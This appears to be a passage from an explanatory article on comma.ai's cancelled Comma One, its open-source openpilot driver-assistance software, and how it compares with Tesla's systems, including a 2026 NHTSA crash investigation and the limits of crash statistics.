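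Roy suspected the letter was a "blessing in disguise". As he understood it, Hotz had never planned more than a limited run for testers that year, and cancelling brought him publicity and time. Roy admitted he was speculating, but he had spoken to Hotz a day after the tweets. Asked whether the letter had really intimidated him, Hotz replied, "I've got two words for you: stealth mode." In The Truth About Cars' *Hotz Cancels Comma One Autonomous Driving Device After NHTSA Information Request* (2016), Tatarevic also wrote that Hotz might be using the letter to drop a product that was "far from complete".

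Hotz later gave Reason a financial explanation that fits Roy's theory fairly well. He expected to sell perhaps 1,000 kits to enthusiasts at a profit of about $400 each, or $400,000 in all, and said a lawsuit would cost more. At the maximum rate, NHTSA's fines would have used up that profit in 19 days. But he could have avoided the fines by answering the letter, so the calculation makes most sense if he expected his answers to lead to more trouble. Most likely, the letter made an unfinished product with a small expected profit look like a bad use of his time. His dislike of regulators and his memory of Sony's lawsuit would have made the decision easier.

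### Whether the kit would have shipped on time

Hotz had a working prototype in October, and five weeks after the letter he published software and hardware plans that other people could use. He could probably have put a few units in testers' cars by 31 December. Tobe reported from Hotz's September presentation that 750 devices were already in test vehicles. That figure is hard to believe, because Hotz counted only 73 drivers using the company's software the following August. The 750 were more likely users of its recording app.

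A general release by the end of the year looks very unlikely. In late September Hotz told Reuters he would market the kit on Kickstarter before Christmas and then on Amazon. Kickstarter campaigns usually collect money first and deliver later, so even under his own plan most buyers would have waited until 2017. The faults on the Reuters drive were only weeks old, and he still had to build the visual warnings he had promised Roy and either resolve the legal question about the mirror or redesign it. His complaint about the user manual also suggests he had no manual ready two months before his deadline.

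Other start-ups had given up on similar kits without a letter from NHTSA. Cruise Automation dropped its kit before General Motors bought the company, and Otto, which planned a kit for lorries, sold itself to Uber. Hotz cancelled the Comma One about six weeks after he accused Cruise, on stage in September, of selling out by abandoning its kit.

### openpilot and the Comma Neo

On 30 November 2016 comma.ai published the code of openpilot and plans for the Comma Neo, a device that owners could build to run it. "Neo" is an anagram of "one". Tatarevic's *Bypasses NHTSA, Releases Self-Driving Technology to the Public* put the cost of the parts at about $700 from six online suppliers. A OnePlus 3 smartphone served as the camera, computer and screen, and a circuit board connected it to the CAN bus. Builders also needed cables, cooling parts and a 3D-printed case. Hotz again compared the assembly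 to IKEA furniture, but New Atlas' *Autopilot for your Honda* noted that it involved a fair amount of soldering.

openpilot worked on two cars, the 2016 Acura ILX with Acura's optional safety package and the 2016 Honda Civic Touring. On the Acura it needed a speed of at least 25 miles an hour. The Honda CR-V Touring required only small changes, while other models would take more work. comma.ai released the code as alpha-quality research software under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change or sell it but comes with no warranty.

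Hotz reasoned that NHTSA's rules covered only products for sale. The agency had told him to meet his obligations before "introducing this product into commerce", and he was now giving away code and instructions. Owners would assemble and install the device themselves, and comma.ai would avoid much of the liability of selling a finished product. NHTSA declined to comment, according to *This Famous iPhone Hacker Is Releasing His Self-Driving Software Into the Wild* (Korosec, 2016), so his theory went untested at the time. Even if Hotz was right about the law, he had not answered the agency's objection, since people can misuse free software as easily as a $999 box. By August 2017 comma.ai was also selling the Panda, an $88 device that could connect openpilot to a car's controls, which blurred the distinction between publishing plans and selling equipment.

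Giving the software away also suited Hotz's larger plan. He told Korosec that he wanted to own a network of self-driving cars, and compared the approach to Google giving away Android to keep people on its services. If 100 people built a Neo, he said, comma.ai would have the second-largest network after Tesla's, and their driving would help train the software. He had expected Andreessen Horowitz to resist the idea, but "they loved it".

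Hotz told Reason that he had released plans for "pretty much exactly what the Comma One was", and that people had misunderstood him when they thought he had cancelled it. But he had tweeted, "The comma one is cancelled." The release met his promises on date and price, coming a month early with parts that cost about $300 less than his limit. But comma.ai had no kit to sell, so anyone who wanted one had to order the components, print a case and solder a circuit board. The release also supported two car models, far short of the March goal of the five most popular cars in America.

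Hotz seemed to recognise the difference, since he told Korosec he still hoped partners would turn the design into a product and ship it. Nine months after the release, he told Zaleski that openpilot had 73 drivers, about 7% of the number of customers he later said he had expected for the Comma One.

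## How comma.ai's system compared with Tesla's, in 2016 and since

Hotz's claim that the Comma One was "about on par" with Autopilot was plausible for the narrow job of keeping a lane and following traffic, but nobody measured how the two systems compared at the time. The evidence is a few journalists' rides and the two systems' feature lists.

The most favorable review came from Alex Roy, who wrote in The Drive in October 2016, after a ride with the Comma One prototype, that it was "functionally superior" to the ten established carmakers' systems he had tested the week before. He thought it was safer because it steered and braked more cautiously than anything on the market. Its warning beep also impressed him, though it sounded only once. He put Tesla years ahead of the older carmakers in awareness of the surroundings, and he did not claim that the Comma One matched Tesla there.

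Roy did not describe the route or how far they went, so his ride is weak evidence about reliability. Two Reuters reporters had a worse experience in September, when the kit lost its connection to the car's sensors on a freeway. Both accounts can be true, because a prototype can drive very well for most of a trip and still fail far too often to sell.

### openpilot and Autopilot in November 2016

comma.ai claimed a little less when it published openpilot at the end of November. Webber (2016), in *American start-up Comma.ai releases open-source autonomous driving kit*, reported that the company considered it "about on par" with the original Autopilot, not quite as advanced as the current version, and better than every other manufacturer's system. Hotz told Bloomberg that Tesla's system was "a bit" better, according to autoevolution's *George Hotz's Comma One Becomes Comma Neo, Is Available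 Online for Free*. He put this down to fleet learning, and he expected to overtake Tesla once the Neo had enough miles behind it.

| | openpilot | Autopilot on Tesla's first hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 2016 Acura ILX and Honda Civic Touring | Model S and Model X |
| Lane changes | None | Yes, when the driver signalled |
| Lowest speed | 18 mph in the Civic, 25 mph in the Acura | Could follow traffic to a stop |
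| Hands off the wheel | Allowed on highways | Switched off after three ignored warnings |
| Users | 73 by August 2017 | More than 100,000 |
| Cost | About $700 in parts | $2,500 at launch, plus the car |

"A bit" understates the difference. The minimum speeds made openpilot useless in stop-and-go traffic, where many drivers most want help. They would also have made Hotz fail the Interstate 405 test that Musk described, unless traffic had been light.

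Openpilot did have one clear advantage over the factory lane keeping in the Honda and Acura. It let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which the factory systems did not allow. It also cost far less than a Tesla.

### Tesla starts again

Tesla's newest cars briefly had fewer driver-assistance features than its older ones. In October 2016 Tesla began fitting cars with a new set of eight cameras and a more powerful computer, and replaced Mobileye's chip with its own vision software. According to Zaleski, Musk said software updates would eventually bring this hardware to Level 5, meaning the driver could stop watching the road altogether. But the software was not ready, and Tesla warned buyers that the new cars would temporarily lack automatic emergency braking, collision warning, lane holding and adaptive cruise control, all of which the older cars had.

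On the day openpilot came out, a Honda Civic with $700 of parts could steer itself on a highway, while a new Model S could not. Most new Teslas received automatic steering in January 2017, at first only up to 45 miles an hour. An update in March raised the limit to 80, and emergency braking returned in April. Tesla had restored most of the main features by about mid-2017, though it took longer to make the steering as smooth as before.

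This was the closest Hotz came to beating a current Tesla, and it happened because Tesla had discarded a working system. The episode also gives reason to doubt his earlier claim that he could outdo Mobileye's vision by himself in three months. Tesla had far more money, engineers and data, and it still needed well over half a year after the new cars went on sale to roughly match the performance it had with Mobileye's chip.

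### From 73 drivers to 30,000 cars

comma.ai grew slowly at first. When Hotz counted 73 openpilot drivers in August 2017, the company had 12 people working in a three-storey house in San Francisco. openpilot and the company's recording app had together collected just over a million miles of driving, according to Zaleski. Tesla's customers had passed 130 million miles on Autopilot more than a year earlier.

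The company eventually sold the kind of finished product it had cancelled in 2016. The comma two went on sale in January 2020 for $999, the same price as the Comma One. The comma three cost $2,199 in 2021, and the comma 3X started at $1,250 in 2023. The comma four returned to $999 in November 2025 and required no subscription, so without adjusting for inflation it was cheaper than the Comma One would have been with its monthly fee. Hotz had stepped back from daily work at the company in 2022, so the later products are a weaker test of him personally.

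By mid-2025 comma.ai was advertising more than 10,000 users. In late 2026 it claimed over 30,000 cars on the road and 414.6 million miles driven, including miles the human drove with the device switched on. comma.ai had earlier said that openpilot drove 56% of the miles. If that still holds, openpilot has driven about 230 million miles under human supervision. The company also says it is second only to Tesla in hands-free miles, which is doubtful because General Motors reported about 700 million for Super Cruise in October 2025.

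comma.ai has made more impressive progress in the range of cars it supports. Its list of *Supported Cars* has 332 entries, up from two in 2016. The 2016 Acura ILX is still on it, and openpilot still cannot steer that car below 25 miles an hour, though it can steer many newer models below that speed. An add-on has to work with whatever steering and brakes the manufacturer fitted, a problem Tesla avoids by building the whole car.

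Some Tesla owners have installed comma.ai's hardware in their cars. Landymore (2026), in *We Are Alarmed to Learn That People Are Installing DIY Self-Driving "Mods"*, described a Model Y owner who let his Tesla subscription lapse and instead used a comma four running sunnypilot, another group's modified version of openpilot.

Hotz's plan to learn driving from examples also took longer to carry out than his 2015 interviews implied. According to *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai's account of its own progress, the company's first driving models that did not use lane lines or other hand-coded features date from 2021. Engineers still wrote the simulator those models trained in. It could imitate only small changes of speed, so the models were trained on too few examples of a car slowing down or speeding up to a sensible pace, and did not reliably choose reasonable highway speeds.

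The company's 2026 release replaced that simulator with a learned one. Comma.ai trained a large neural network on 2.5 million minutes of video from customers' cars, until it could predict what the cameras would see after a given movement of the steering or pedals. A much smaller network then learned to drive in the scenes that the first network predicted, while the trainers added errors such as delayed steering so that it would learn to recover. The company says that users of the test version came to prefer the new model's speed control to the older cruise control, which is reasonable evidence of comfort but little evidence of safety.

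### The Consumer Reports ranking

Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, published the best independent evidence for comma.ai in November 2020. It gave openpilot, running on a comma two device, 78 points out of 100, more than any carmaker's system it tested that year. Super Cruise came next with 69, and Autopilot scored 57.

Openpilot's 21-point lead came largely from keeping drivers engaged, which NHTSA had pressed in its 2016 letter, rather than from driving better. The score also covered how well a system performed, how easy it was to use, how clearly it showed when it was safe to use, and what it did if the driver stopped responding. Autopilot was at or near the top for performance but scored far lower than openpilot on keeping drivers engaged. comma.ai's device used a camera to watch the driver's face, while Tesla then relied on sensing a hand on the wheel.

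Autopilot fared worse in later tests, but they did not establish how openpilot compared. In January 2023, Consumer Reports rated twelve carmakers' systems, placing Ford's BlueCruise first and Autopilot seventh, but did not include openpilot. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, rated the safeguards of both Autopilot and Tesla's more advanced system "poor", Quartz reported. BlueCruise got the same grade, despite having come first in the Consumer Reports ratings. When comma.ai launched the comma four, it was still advertising openpilot as the highest-rated driver assistance on the road, five years after the only comparison in which openpilot came first.

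### City streets and driverless taxis

Tesla's lead in the range of things the car can do is far wider than it was in 2016. In October 2020, Tesla gave a few customers Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system for city streets that follows a route, turns at junctions and changes lanes while the driver supervises. It offered FSD to all its North American buyers in November 2022. An experimental mode in openpilot can stop for red lights and stop signs, and comma.ai has added the assisted lane changes that Hotz left out in 2016. But the company still describes its product as lane centring and adaptive cruise control.

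In 2015, Musk forecast complete autonomy around the end of 2017. More than eight years after that date, Tesla owners using FSD still had to supervise it. Tesla started carrying taxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat. According to a March 2026 Associated Press report in Newsday, Musk was promising taxis with nobody behind the wheel in several US cities that year. Tesla was also about to start making the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. A limited taxi service would not fulfil the 2015 forecast, because Musk had been talking about complete autonomy.

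That March, NHTSA also escalated an investigation of whether FSD detects when glare, fog or dust has obscured its cameras' view. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) puts the number of cars under investigation at 3,203,754, about a hundred times comma.ai's fleet.

### The 2026 investigation of comma.ai

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of comma.ai's products on 21 September 2026, nearly ten years after its first letter to the company, Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*. The evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, covers openpilot and an estimated 30,000 comma three, comma 3X and comma four devices. In five crashes, cars fitted with the devices hit stopped or slow-moving vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people, and 11 others were injured, some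 seriously.

The agency said openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" the vehicles ahead. It had confirmed that the system was on or engaged in several of the crashes. *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), in the Chinese trade magazine 汽车商业评论, pointed out that being on is different from being engaged, because a device can have power while the human is driving.

Modified software further complicates the question. In February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on, killing two passengers in the back of the Toyota. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a third-party version of openpilot, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026). In its own crash report, which Lambert found in NHTSA's public data, comma.ai also said the device appeared to have been running third-party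 software.

If the modification caused the crash, comma.ai's own version of openpilot may not be at fault. But comma.ai chose to publish code that anyone could alter, and it sells the hardware that runs the altered versions. The fault may also lie in something the original and modified versions share. The company warns that openpilot's cruise control may perform poorly when a vehicle in the same lane is not moving, and that the design limits how hard it can brake. Those limits make openpilot less able to stop for a parked police car at highway speed.

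This weakness is common to the whole industry. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) investigated two fatal 2024 crashes in which BlueCruise failed to stop for stationary vehicles, and concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the system contributed to both. comma.ai's advertising, which NHTSA quoted, is a further problem because it promises "hands free driving for the car you already have" and hours without intervention, while the company's instructions tell the driver to be ready to take over at any moment.

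### Why crash counts cannot rank the two systems

NHTSA's investigations of Tesla involve far more crashes. In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which covers 2,031,220 cars, NHTSA examined whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers engaged. The agency identified 467 crashes involving Autopilot, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, and Quartz reported that at least 13 of the crashes the agency investigated were fatal. Tesla recalled nearly all its US cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings, and NHTSA then opened a new inquiry into whether the fix worked.

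| Investigation | Cars or devices | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| comma.ai, opened 2026 | About 30,000 | 5 | 2 |
| Autopilot, closed 2024 | 2,031,220 | 467 | At least 13 |
| FSD in poor visibility, upgraded 2026 | 3,203,754 | 9 | 1 |

Crashes per vehicle are a poor measure of safety here, because a car whose owner uses the system daily counts the same as one whose owner never turns it on. By that measure, comma.ai looks slightly safer on all crashes, with about 17 per 100,000 devices compared with 23 per 100,000 cars for Autopilot, but about ten times more dangerous on fatal crashes, with 6.7 compared with 0.6. A fair comparison needs the miles each system drove on similar roads and the crashes that happened during those miles.

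The crashes are not comparable either. The comma.ai investigation covers only crashes into a vehicle in the same lane, and the FSD investigation covers only crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA identified its nine FSD crashes from manufacturers' crash reports and the press, and Tesla told the agency that it may have reported too few because of gaps in its data, according to CBT News. Ford learned of one fatal BlueCruise crash from a social media post two weeks later, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. A company that receives more data from its cars will tend to report more crashes, and may look worse as a result. NHTSA avoids drawing such comparisons from its crash reports. In a presentation of the data, the agency's Espeland (2026) calls the statistics descriptive and says the presentation makes no safety claims.

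comma.ai's mileage allows a rough calculation, though not a verdict. Three deaths in about 230 million assisted miles would be 1.3 per 100 million, close to the 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock gave for American driving as a whole. But people use openpilot mostly on highways, which are safer than other roads, and there may have been fatal crashes of other types. Two fatal crashes are also very few. By the usual 95% standard, chance alone could have made the observed rate of such crashes eight times too high or nearly four times too low.
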